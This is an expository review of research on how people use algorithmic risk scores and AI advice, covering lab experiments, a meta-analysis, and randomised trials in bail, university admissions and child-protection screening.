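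Keeping human judges for the sake of dignity can mean that more people are wrongly jailed. In an invented example, judges wrongly jail 8 defendants in 100 and a system wrongly jails 5. Keeping the judges gives all 100 a chance of recognition, but three more of them are wrongly jailed. Rubel and colleagues warn that algorithms can "herd" people by adding up their interests as if those interests belonged to one person. That objection has little force here, because a defendant who knows nothing special about their own case is less likely to be wrongly jailed under the system. Many such defendants would probably choose the system, but one with unusual circumstances that it ignores might reasonably choose the judge.

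Appeals can bring back both error and unequal treatment, even though they seem to help people wronged by an automated decision while keeping the system consistent. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical automated grading system in which mostly wealthy parents appeal against low grades that their children deserved. If human reviewers give in, total errors rise and the benefit goes to families who know how to complain. The essay concludes that a review should examine how well the whole system works, as well as the individual case.

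When teachers in Houston found mistakes in their scores, the district refused to correct them because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could have changed everyone else's scores. But if correcting one teacher's data would change other teachers' scores, those scores were wrong too. An appeal by one teacher could have led to fairer results for colleagues who had never complained.

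## Laboratory experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

Susienka expected that people with the power to override a system would seldom use it. Experimenters can test predictions like this by giving people the same cases with and without a score. In the experiments on risk scores, participants departed from the score quite often, which usually made their predictions less accurate. They still predicted more accurately with a score than without one, but less accurately than the score alone.

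### The standard design

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, used a typical design. They started with records of felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial, which showed whether each one had missed court or been arrested again. They built a tool to predict these violations from five facts, including age and earlier missed court dates. Its AUC was 0.67, about the same as for real pretrial tools. They recruited 554 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of a violation. The profiles gave the tool's five facts plus race and gender. A randomly chosen group of participants also saw the tool's estimates.

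Participants earned a bonus for accuracy, based on one minus the Brier penalty. For a predicted risk of 30%, the reward was 0.91 if the defendant committed no violation and 0.51 if the defendant committed one.

The design also measures how much the tool's advice changes people's estimates. Let *c* be the average estimate for a defendant without the tool, *t* the average with it, and *r* the tool's own estimate. The tool's influence is (*t* − *c*)/(*r* − *c*). If the average estimate is 50% without the tool and 38% with it, and the tool's estimate is 30%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. The average influence in this experiment was 0.61, so people gave the tool somewhat more weight than their own judgement.

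### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Early experiments seemed to disagree about whether people trust algorithmic advice too little or too much. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

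Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included forecasting which songs would be popular. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who relied on the advice less than lay people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate.

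The two results are compatible. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, point out that participants in the 2015 study who had not seen the algorithm perform were indifferent or preferred it. Bail judges may be more likely to become averse to algorithms than people in a one-off experiment, because they sometimes learn that a defendant with a low score has committed a new offence.

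Researchers who study automation bias distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses the system's mistake, from commission errors, in which the person follows the system despite contrary evidence. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system and found that incorrect advice affected the participants' judgements.

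A person can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, by trusting a good score too little in ordinary cases but still following it in the few where it is plainly wrong. Their average level of trust is therefore a poor predictor of how well they would catch the score's mistakes.

### Better than people alone, worse than the tool

In Green and Chen's first experiment, the average reward was 0.756 for people without the tool, 0.786 for people with it and 0.807 for the tool alone. Only 24% of the people who saw the tool's estimates did better than the tool, and some of them were probably lucky, since each judged only 25 defendants. Of the 156 people who described their strategy, 10 said they had followed the tool completely, and they earned the highest average reward.

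Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, ran a larger version with 1,156 people who assessed defendants and 732 who assessed loan applicants. The last row of the table is calculated from the share of cases that ended badly, which was 32.3% for defendants and 26% for loans.

| Source of the predictions | Average reward, defendants | Average reward, loans |
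|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the tool's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

A participant who ignored the profiles and always answered 30% would have done slightly better than the average person with the tool. The tool may therefore have helped partly by showing people roughly how common bad outcomes are, rather than which defendants or applicants were riskier. An experienced loan officer probably knows the usual default rate already and might gain less from a score.

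Participants were also poor judges of their own accuracy and the tool's. The researchers tried five ways of presenting the estimates. In all five, more confident participants did no better, and people did not rate the tool more highly when it was more accurate. In nine of ten comparisons, people relied on the tool no more when its estimate was good than when it was bad.

Sele and Chugunova tested whether people correct the worst mistakes in the recommendations they receive. They asked 292 people, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants received recommendations from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were about equally accurate on average. One group had to accept the recommendation, while the other could adjust it.

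The second group changed 63% of the recommendations and made them slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't change the recommendations, yet the second group was more confident in its predictions. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were wrong by at least 26 points and 64% of the others. When they corrected one of these large errors, they moved the recommendation by less than when they changed the others.

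The monitors had almost no chance of spotting these errors, because they saw the same nine facts about each student as the model. Nothing on the screen showed them when a student had done far better than those facts suggested. The gap between 60% and 64% is also small, so it is fairer to say that people couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones than that they were drawn to the wrong cases. Green and Chen's participants were in a similar position, since the only extra facts they had were the defendant's race and gender. The experiments are good evidence that people with little or no extra information make a score's predictions worse, but they are weak evidence about reviewers who know more than the tool, for example because they have just heard from the defence lawyer.

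### Different responses to black and white defendants

People may also apply the same score differently to different groups. In *Disparate Interactions*, when the tool's estimate was higher than participants' own, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When its estimate was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both. Participants also set 30% of their predictions about black defendants above the tool's estimate, compared with 22% for white defendants.

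Green and Chen attribute much of the racial difference in participants' departures from the tool to double counting. Black defendants in the data had more prior arrests and convictions on average, and participants raised their risk estimates for these even though the tool had already counted them. Once the analysis controlled for such factors, race was not significantly associated with departures from the tool.

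The effects on predictions were modest. Where the tool's estimate was higher, seeing it raised people's estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, and the tool improved accuracy by about the same proportion for both. But the larger experiment by Green and Chen found differences in the same direction however they presented the tool. A court that checked only its tool for racial bias would miss this problem, because it arises when people read the scores.

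### Predicting risk and deciding what to do about it

A score could change how much people care about risk as well as how risky they think someone is. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to separate these effects. Some of the 2,140 lay participants estimated risks, while others decided whether to detain defendants or refuse government home-improvement loans that help people on low incomes. Within each group, some participants saw a tool's estimates and some did not. Asking one person for both an estimate and a decision would have drawn attention to risk, so the researchers used the first group's average estimates to infer how risky the second group thought each person was.

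For loans, the tool lowered people's average estimate of the risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. Lower estimates should have reduced refusals, but the refusal rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change that could be due to chance. At a perceived risk of 30%, the estimated probability of refusal was 8.7% without the tool and 18.8% with it. The researchers conclude that the tool made people more averse to risk, which cancelled the benefit of their better predictions.

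A simpler possible explanation is that people asked for a percentage copied the one on the screen, while those deciding yes or no ignored it. Refusals would then stay about the same, as they did, and the deciders' unchanged view of the risk would look like greater caution in the analysis. Green and Chen acknowledge that they could not measure the deciders' own estimates, but they consider the other group's estimates a reasonable substitute.

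The tool did change decisions about defendants, by making people respond more strongly to differences in risk. Detention became less likely for someone with a perceived risk of 30% and more likely for someone at 60%. In simulations, this cut detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for black defendants, which widened the racial gap by 1.9 points.

Whether this was an improvement depends on what the court wants. A court that wants to reserve detention for the riskiest defendants might welcome it, and fewer people of both races went to jail in the simulations. The researchers object that a tool would be changing policy without any debate. The participants didn't seem to notice the change either, since those who had seen the tool expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

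### When people and AI do better together

These results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

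| Performance of people and AI together | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

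In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, as a bail judge does. Results were better on average for creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, but only 34 results came from these tasks and the gain could be due to chance.

Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended strongly on which was better to begin with. In one set of experiments, they classified photographs of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time and the two together 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

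This is discouraging for risk scores, since formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. But results varied widely around the averages, and most of that variation remains unexplained. Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, as an institution might if staff gathered facts and a formula made the forecast. Their average result was positive but very uncertain.

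The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025) describes disappointing results from giving AI to fact-checkers and radiologists, so the problem also affects professionals. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review found that algorithmic advice had only modest effects on predictions of criminal risk in laboratory studies. In one study, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

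They also question a well-known experiment in which lay people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Participants learned the outcome after every case, which judges do not, and people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. If people predict less accurately than that experiment suggested, more decisions belong in the last row of the table, where the AI was more accurate than the person and adding the person made the results worse.

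### Biased advice from language models

The meta-analysis includes studies only up to June 2023, so it doesn't cover the language models that employers can now use to assess applicants. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews audits of such models. In one audit, seven of ten models showed significant bias against men in at least one industry. In another, models modestly favoured women. These audits included models as old as GPT-3.5, so the size and direction of the bias may have changed since.

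A biased recommendation matters less if the recruiter corrects it. In an experiment reported in *BiasLab* (2026), people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations. When a race-biased AI made recommendations, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

The 90% figure is a maximum, and it depends partly on how biased the advice was. Suppose an AI always recommends the candidate from one group. If people follow it in 80% of choices and pick evenly in the rest, they choose that group 80% + 10% = 90% of the time. Now suppose the AI recommends a woman over an equally good man in 55% of choices. The same people would choose the woman 44% + 10% = 54% of the time. They would pass on most of the AI's bias in both cases, but it would be much harder to notice in the second.

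Examining each recommendation more closely may not reveal the bias, because preferring one qualified candidate over another usually seems reasonable. The bias shows up only across many choices, and a manager like Karlan's Hallie, who sees 15 names from a filter, has too few to detect a slight bias. The employer would have to compare recommendations across hundreds of applicants to find it.

Biased advice can also affect whether an employer uses AI. *BiasLab* found that the language models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, so it warns organisations not to rely on a model's opinion when deciding whether to adopt the practice.

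### Lay participants, low stakes and tidy cases

Most of the experiments on risk scores used lay people. Green and Chen defend this by pointing out that judges and financial professionals have many of the same biases as everyone else. They also cite a simulated sentencing exercise with 340 judges, in which seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one.

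Professionals may give scores less weight than lay people do, as the forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues did. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field trial at an American university in which showing admissions officers the more favourable of two scores made little difference to an applicant's chances. Experiments with lay people could therefore exaggerate how closely officials will follow a score.

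Participants also have less at stake than judges. In *Disparate Interactions*, they could earn up to two dollars extra for accurate predictions, and half finished the task within 12 minutes, which is less than 30 seconds per defendant. A judge may have a few minutes per defendant, but also faces consequences for the decision. If a released defendant kills someone, newspapers may name the judge, whereas nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. This gives judges a reason to detain even people with low risk scores, and no bonus for accuracy can reproduce that incentive.

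The cases are much tidier than real ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants get the same relevant facts about every defendant, while real judges have to deal with police reports, victims' statements and unstructured clinical assessments. In their notation, the vignette removes *U*, the unrecorded information, and much of ε, the noise. Without *U*, people look worse than they might be in court, because they have no chance to discover that a defendant missed a hearing by going to the wrong courthouse. But they also look better with less noise, because they aren't distracted by a defendant's irritating manner or a long morning in court. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

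Experimenters could hide a decisive fact in a long police report, among irrelevant remarks about the defendant's demeanour, and count how often participants override the score correctly and how often they do so wrongly.

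## Randomised trials inside working institutions

Hiding a decisive fact in a police report would make a laboratory case more realistic. Some researchers have gone further and run experiments on real decisions, made by officials with their usual files and workload. Judges given a score changed some bail decisions without any measurable benefit, but child-protection workers given one seem to have protected children better.

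### What random assignment adds

An office that adopts a score often changes other things at the same time, so comparing results before and after can mislead. Comparing cases where officials followed the score with cases where they overrode it can also mislead, because an official may override a score for a reason that isn't in the file. If a computer randomly selects which cases come with a score, the cases with and without one should be alike on average, including in facts that weren't recorded. Any difference in results too large to be chance then comes from the score.

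Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that random assignment also solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose a court handles two randomly formed groups of 100 defendants. Without a score, the judge releases 70 people without cash bail, and 56 of them stay out of trouble. With a score, the judge releases 75, and 60 stay out of trouble. False negatives, the people who get into trouble after release, rise from 14 to 15. Because of selective labels, nobody can count the false positives directly. But because the groups were formed randomly, about the same number of people in each, say *N*, would have stayed out of trouble if released. The false positives are those who were not released, so there are *N* − 56 without the score and *N* − 60 with it. The score therefore prevented four false positives, whatever *N* is. This works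 only if the score affects defendants through the court's decision and in no other way.

The most direct test of a score's influence would be to show officials deliberately high scores for some people and deliberately low ones for others. Lee and colleagues rejected this design for their admissions trial because it would have meant knowingly disadvantaging some applicants. Withholding the score in half the cases is easier to defend when nobody knows whether it helps. Basing decisions on the score alone is harder to defend, and *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes it as legally and practically infeasible in child protection. None of the trials here includes a group of cases decided by a tool alone, so researchers can only estimate how well the tool would have done by itself.

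### Two scores for the same applicant

The university in the admissions trial had made standardised tests optional during the pandemic, while applications were rising. It wanted a signal that would help officers notice strong applicants, so the researchers trained models on past applications to predict whom the university would admit. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10, with 10 for the applicants most likely to get in. They could use the score to decide which applications to read first, but the university never used it to admit or reject anyone automatically. Officers also had recommendation letters, which were not among the models' inputs.

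The researchers built two models with the same method and the same kinds of information. They trained one on the 2020–21 admissions cycle and the other on both 2019–20 and 2020–21. When tested on other applicants, the models had AUCs that differed by only about 0.01. But they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the trial, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 points on the ten-point scale.

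Equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Here, the extra year of data raised the scores of applicants from families without a college graduate by about half a point on average. An applicant could therefore get a better or worse score depending on whether that year was included, a choice that had nothing to do with them.

Predictive multiplicity also helped the researchers avoid the ethical problem. For each applicant, they chose at random which model's score the officers would see. Nobody knew which model would work better that year, so they weren't knowingly giving anyone a score from the worse model. They acknowledge that some applicants still got a less favourable score than the other model would have given them.

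Lee and colleagues define *algorithmic sensitivity* as the effect on admissions of showing officers the higher of an applicant's two scores instead of the lower. Among applicants whose two scores differ, it is the share the university would admit if officers saw the higher scores minus the share it would admit if they saw the lower ones. If those shares were 40% and 30%, the sensitivity would be 10 percentage points.

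The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4% of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. Showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one may have had no effect, and an effect much larger than one point is unlikely.

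But one percentage point is a lot when the university admits only 5.44% of all applicants. For the applicants in question, a rise from 4% to 5% would improve their chances by a quarter. The trial rules out a large effect on the make-up of the class, but the effect could still be large enough to matter to an applicant.

In about 45% of the disagreements, the two scores were only one point apart, a difference an officer might reasonably ignore. If officers were following the scores, larger gaps should have had larger effects, but the effects showed no pattern. When the first model gave the higher score, showing that score lowered admissions by 3.7 percentage points if the gap was three and raised them by 2.8 if the gap was four. Many of the disagreements concerned applicants in the middle of the range, who had little chance with either score. The researchers therefore looked separately at 3,561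 applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model. Showing the higher score made no clear difference for them either, although the estimate is less precise because the group is smaller.

The trial can't show whether the officers ignored the score or gave it some weight but treated small differences as unimportant. It also had no measure of a good decision, since admissions officers weigh many aims and there is no agreed list of the applicants who should have been admitted. Officers who ignored the score could still have been inconsistent or unfair in other ways.

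The trial also doesn't show whether having a score made a difference, because every application came with one. Perhaps a high score from either model led officers to read an application early, and some of those applicants got in as a result. Testing this would require a group of applications without scores. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but the same pattern would appear if no officer had ever looked at a score, because the models were good at predicting admissions. Lee and colleagues nonetheless treat the pattern as a sign that the scores mattered.

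### The PSA in two court systems

In the Dane County trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of bail hearings and decided without scores in the other half. The judge could require cash bail or release the person on a signature, without payment. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the interim data, which Grimon and Mills note came from a single judge.

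| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | Cases without the PSA | Cases with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Release | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendations in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see them, and in 75.5% when the judge did. Most of the agreement in the second group would therefore have occurred without the PSA. An institution that measures its staff's reliance on a score by how often they agree with it can overestimate that reliance. The judge required cash bail about equally often without the PSA (25.2% of cases) and with it (25.6%), so the PSA mainly changed who had to pay.

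These changes did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted it as an error to impose cash bail on someone who would have caused no trouble after release, or to release someone who then caused trouble. They found no significant change in either kind of error, whether trouble meant a missed court date, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues also found little overall effect on decisions, though there were signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

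Only the cases where the judge and the tool disagreed matter for comparing them. In the group without the PSA, the judge released 195 people for whom the tool recommended bail, and required bail from 89 people whom the tool would have released. The court later learned how the 195 behaved but can't know how the 89 would have behaved without bail. Even so, the outcomes for the 195 limit how well the tool could have done. If, say, four-fifths of them came to court, the tool would have imposed needless bail on 156 people, while the judge imposed needless bail on at most 89 whom the tool would have released.

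Reasoning this way, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have produced more false positives than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. The difference in false negatives was not statistically significant. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly preferable if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then missed court. The trial did not clearly favour either the judge or the tool for a court that considered missed hearings worse than needless bail.

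The result does not show that the judge had better information than the score provided. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge, and a more lenient local grid could have removed many of the tool's false positives. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had the language model Llama 3 make decisions from the PSA's facts alone, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. That is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable and could read the whole file.

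Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Prosecutors and defence lawyers had also received the PSA, so the trial tested its effect on the whole courtroom. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% were released on a signature when the court had the PSA, compared with 58% when it didn't. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were arrested for something new, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

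One of two explanations that Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer is that the PSA didn't separate defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The PSA separated defendants much more clearly in New Mexico, so a tool that works well in one place may not work well in another.

The other explanation is that bail rarely changed what people did. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay bail. If the PSA led the court to require bail from 13 more people in every 100, and bail kept 5% of those 13 from misbehaving, the change would prevent misconduct by fewer than one person in 100. Even a perfect forecast of risk could not have achieved much by changing bail decisions.

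In Utah, where judges were much harsher than the tool, the PSA moved them in the opposite direction, towards leniency. Imai and colleagues report that judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had no PSA and 23.6% when they had it. Agreement with the recommendations rose from about 42% to 48%, nearly the same increase as in Dane County. Judges with the PSA still required bail against its advice in 46.1% of all cases. Within two years, police rearrested about 16% of defendants in the group without the PSA and 17% in the group with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A county might consider the greater leniency an improvement, since it came without a clear rise in new arrests.

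### A risk score for child-protection teams

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers reviewed new reports of suspected abuse or neglect and chose which families to investigate. They had time to send an investigator in only about 30% of cases.

The team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child in a random set of families. The tool predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, as did the Allegheny screening tool on which it built. It used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection. Workers could look up nearly all of these themselves, but the score saved them from piecing the history together. The tool did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard. It gave no recommendation, and workers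 were free to ignore the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it.

The trial covered 4,681 children. A family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again, so the researchers could compare children whose teams always had access to the score with children whose teams never did. They measured success using hospital records from across the state, which didn't depend on the agency's own decisions. They counted six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries or drug exposure, and averaged them into a "harm index".

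Access to the score lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 5% of trials. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child to 0.13, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance in 7% of trials, just above the usual 5% threshold. All six counts improved. The researchers had chosen the counts in advance, but not this way of combining them. Most other ways of combining them gave similar results. This is moderate evidence that access to the score helped.

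The teams achieved this without investigating more families or making more visits to children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better which other facts to rely on. Children whom the agency did not investigate suffered less harm later when the team had the score, which suggests that the team was screening out children at lower risk. Investigators, who couldn't see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6% in the other group.

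The score was useful but did not lead to more investigations of high-scoring children, possibly because workers were judging where a visit would help rather than where risk was highest. The agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score during the previous year, and another visit might have added little. The new allegation could also matter more than the family's past. For example, state law required an investigation if a child with no history made a clear allegation of sexual abuse, while a complaint about a family with a long history might not amount to abuse or neglect.

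Notes from the team meetings suggest how the score helped. Teams that had it were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody. They were also more likely, by a similar amount, to use words that separated the present from the past, such as "new" and "prior". The score already summed up the family's history, so teams may have had more attention left for what had changed. In Wu's terms, the score seems to have been a good bias on attention. The benefits appeared almost entirely in complex cases, such as those where the notes contained question marks or words like "unclear". But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any prompt to think about the family's history would have worked as well as the number.

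They also found signs that the score reduced racial disparities. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. Differences in harm between richer and poorer children, and between other groups, also narrowed, but the change was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result here because of an error in the analysis, which the researchers have since corrected.

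Grimon and Mills conclude from simulations that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have. That conclusion is less secure than the main result because it depends on estimates of what would have happened to children under decisions nobody made.

A second trial makes it less likely that the Colorado result was luck. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records for a random set of cases. The score reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. But it worked differently from the Colorado score. Supervisors arranged more services and foster care for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Some of the fall in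 reports may be due to the foster placements themselves, since a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom people might have reported.

### Algorithm-assisted advising at Georgia State

College advisers also use scores to decide whom to help. From 2016 to 2020, Georgia State University ran a randomised trial of a programme that combined intensive advising and degree planning with algorithmic warnings about students who might be in difficulty, such as those at risk of dropping out. Advisers had to decide how to respond to the warnings.

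In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues studied the advisers' discretion using the programme's records and qualitative evidence. According to Lee and colleagues, Schechtman's team estimated that advisers plausibly chose about two-thirds of their interventions using information that the algorithm did not have. The team also found that an adviser's style affected how students did.

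This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the trial randomised the whole programme, not the warnings. The analysis of discretion covers only students who received the advising. It can show that advisers often acted on something other than an alert, but it can't compare them with similar advisers who had no algorithm, or show that the two-thirds of interventions based on other information did more good than the rest.

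### Why the results differ

The trials put scores to different uses, and they also had different ideas of success.

| Trial | Who saw the score | What else they had | What differed at random | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, admissions | Admissions officers | Essays and recommendation letters | Which of two scores officers saw | None, only whether the score changed admissions |
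| Ben-Michael and colleagues, bail in Dane County | A judge and the lawyers | A police account and a live hearing | Whether the court saw the score | Fewer wrong decisions about bail |
| Grimon and Mills, child protection | Teams of about five workers | The new allegation and family records | Whether the team could see the score | Fewer hospital visits that suggest harm |
| Schechtman and colleagues, advising | College advisers | Meetings with students | Whether a student got the whole programme | Better student outcomes |

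A likely reason the score helped in Colorado and not in Dane County is that it saved the Colorado workers more reading. The PSA, used in Dane County, adds up nine facts that a judge can read in a minute. The Colorado child-protection score summarised hundreds of facts scattered across old records, for workers who had to decide within minutes. It also came without a recommendation, so a team had to work out for itself what a score of 17 meant for the family under discussion. Unrecorded information can't by itself explain the difference, since officials had some in both places.

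The decisions also differed in how much they could achieve. If bail changes the behaviour of only 5% of defendants, better bail decisions can't do much good, whereas a visit to the right family may stop a child from being hurt. Teams may also use a score better than individuals do, because somebody has to explain to colleagues why it should or shouldn't count. None of the trials varied these features one at a time, so these explanations remain guesses.

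In both trials, judging the score by whether staff followed it would have led to the wrong conclusion. In Dane County, the judge's decisions moved 5.6 percentage points closer to the PSA's recommendations, but defendants behaved no differently. In Colorado, high-scoring children were no more likely to get an investigation, but fewer children were hospitalised with injuries.

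## What court and parole records show when officials depart from a score

Ordinary court records cover far more decisions than randomised trials, which have covered only a few courts and offices. The records include thousands of decisions in which a judge overrode a tool's recommendation, and they suggest that most bail judges override badly and a few do it well. Sentencing records are harder to interpret because judges may lawfully pursue aims that no risk score predicts.

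### Two obstacles to judging an override

Researchers can count how many lenient overrides turned out well, but they can't do the same for harsh ones, because records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. This is known as the selective labels problem. Researchers could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. That assumption would be about right if a judge jailed people for reasons unrelated to risk, such as rudeness, but unfair to a judge who had a good reason missing from the file, such as a threat to flee.

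The other obstacle is that judges may have goals besides preventing the predicted outcome. Suppose a judge has to sentence 100 people aged 19, of whom 50 will reoffend if they stay out of prison, and 100 people aged 40, of whom 40 will. The judge imprisons only the older group, so ten more people reoffend than if the judge had imprisoned only the younger one. The records would look the same whether the judge underestimated the risk from the younger group or knew the risk exactly but thought that 19-year-olds were less to blame for what they did.

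### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Many courts assign bail cases by rota, so defendants are matched with judges almost at random, which researchers call *quasi-random assignment*. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants on average, and researchers can learn from the lenient judges' records how some of the defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released.

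Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with 100 similar defendants releases 80, and 15 of them miss court. Researchers can use an algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. If five of those ten missed court, the remaining 80 include 13 who did, compared with the strict judge's 15. The algorithm chose the extra ten better than the strict judge did, and researchers observed every outcome they needed for the comparison. This method works only for jailing more people, because it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the lenient judge had jailed.

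*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares bail judges in New York City with a machine-learning model, using quasi-random assignment among other methods. In simulations, following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, which is what the model predicted. Violent crime also fell in the simulations, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

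These figures assume a court that always follows the model, but in real courts a judge sees the score and may disregard it. The simulations also depend on an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and the gains would be smaller if judges had good unrecorded reasons for jailing them. The economist Ashesh Rambachan adds, in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022), that pooling the judges' decisions treats all the judges as having the same priorities and equally good private information.

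### Mistakes that a judge's priorities can't explain

Rambachan examined the New York judges one at a time and made weaker assumptions about their preferences. He first proved that some assumption about preferences is necessary. If every fact about a defendant could matter to a judge for its own sake, no pattern of decisions would show that the judge had predicted badly. For example, a judge who jailed only people with clean records might prefer to jail them.

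He therefore assumed that some facts, such as earlier missed court dates, matter to judges only because they help to predict whether someone will miss court again. But a defendant's race might affect a judge's decisions in other ways, so one version of the test compares only defendants of the same race. For example, the people whom a judge releases from one group might miss court 45% of the time, while the records of more lenient judges show that at most 30% of those whom the judge jails from another group would have missed court. Strictness can't explain this, because any judge, strict or lenient, should release the second set of people first. Information that only the judge had can't explain it either, because both rates already reflect whatever the judge knew when choosing whom to release.

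At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind between 2008 and 2013. Others may have made mistakes that the test could not detect. The judges who failed the test distinguished too little between defendants whose records indicated very low risk and those whose records indicated very high risk.

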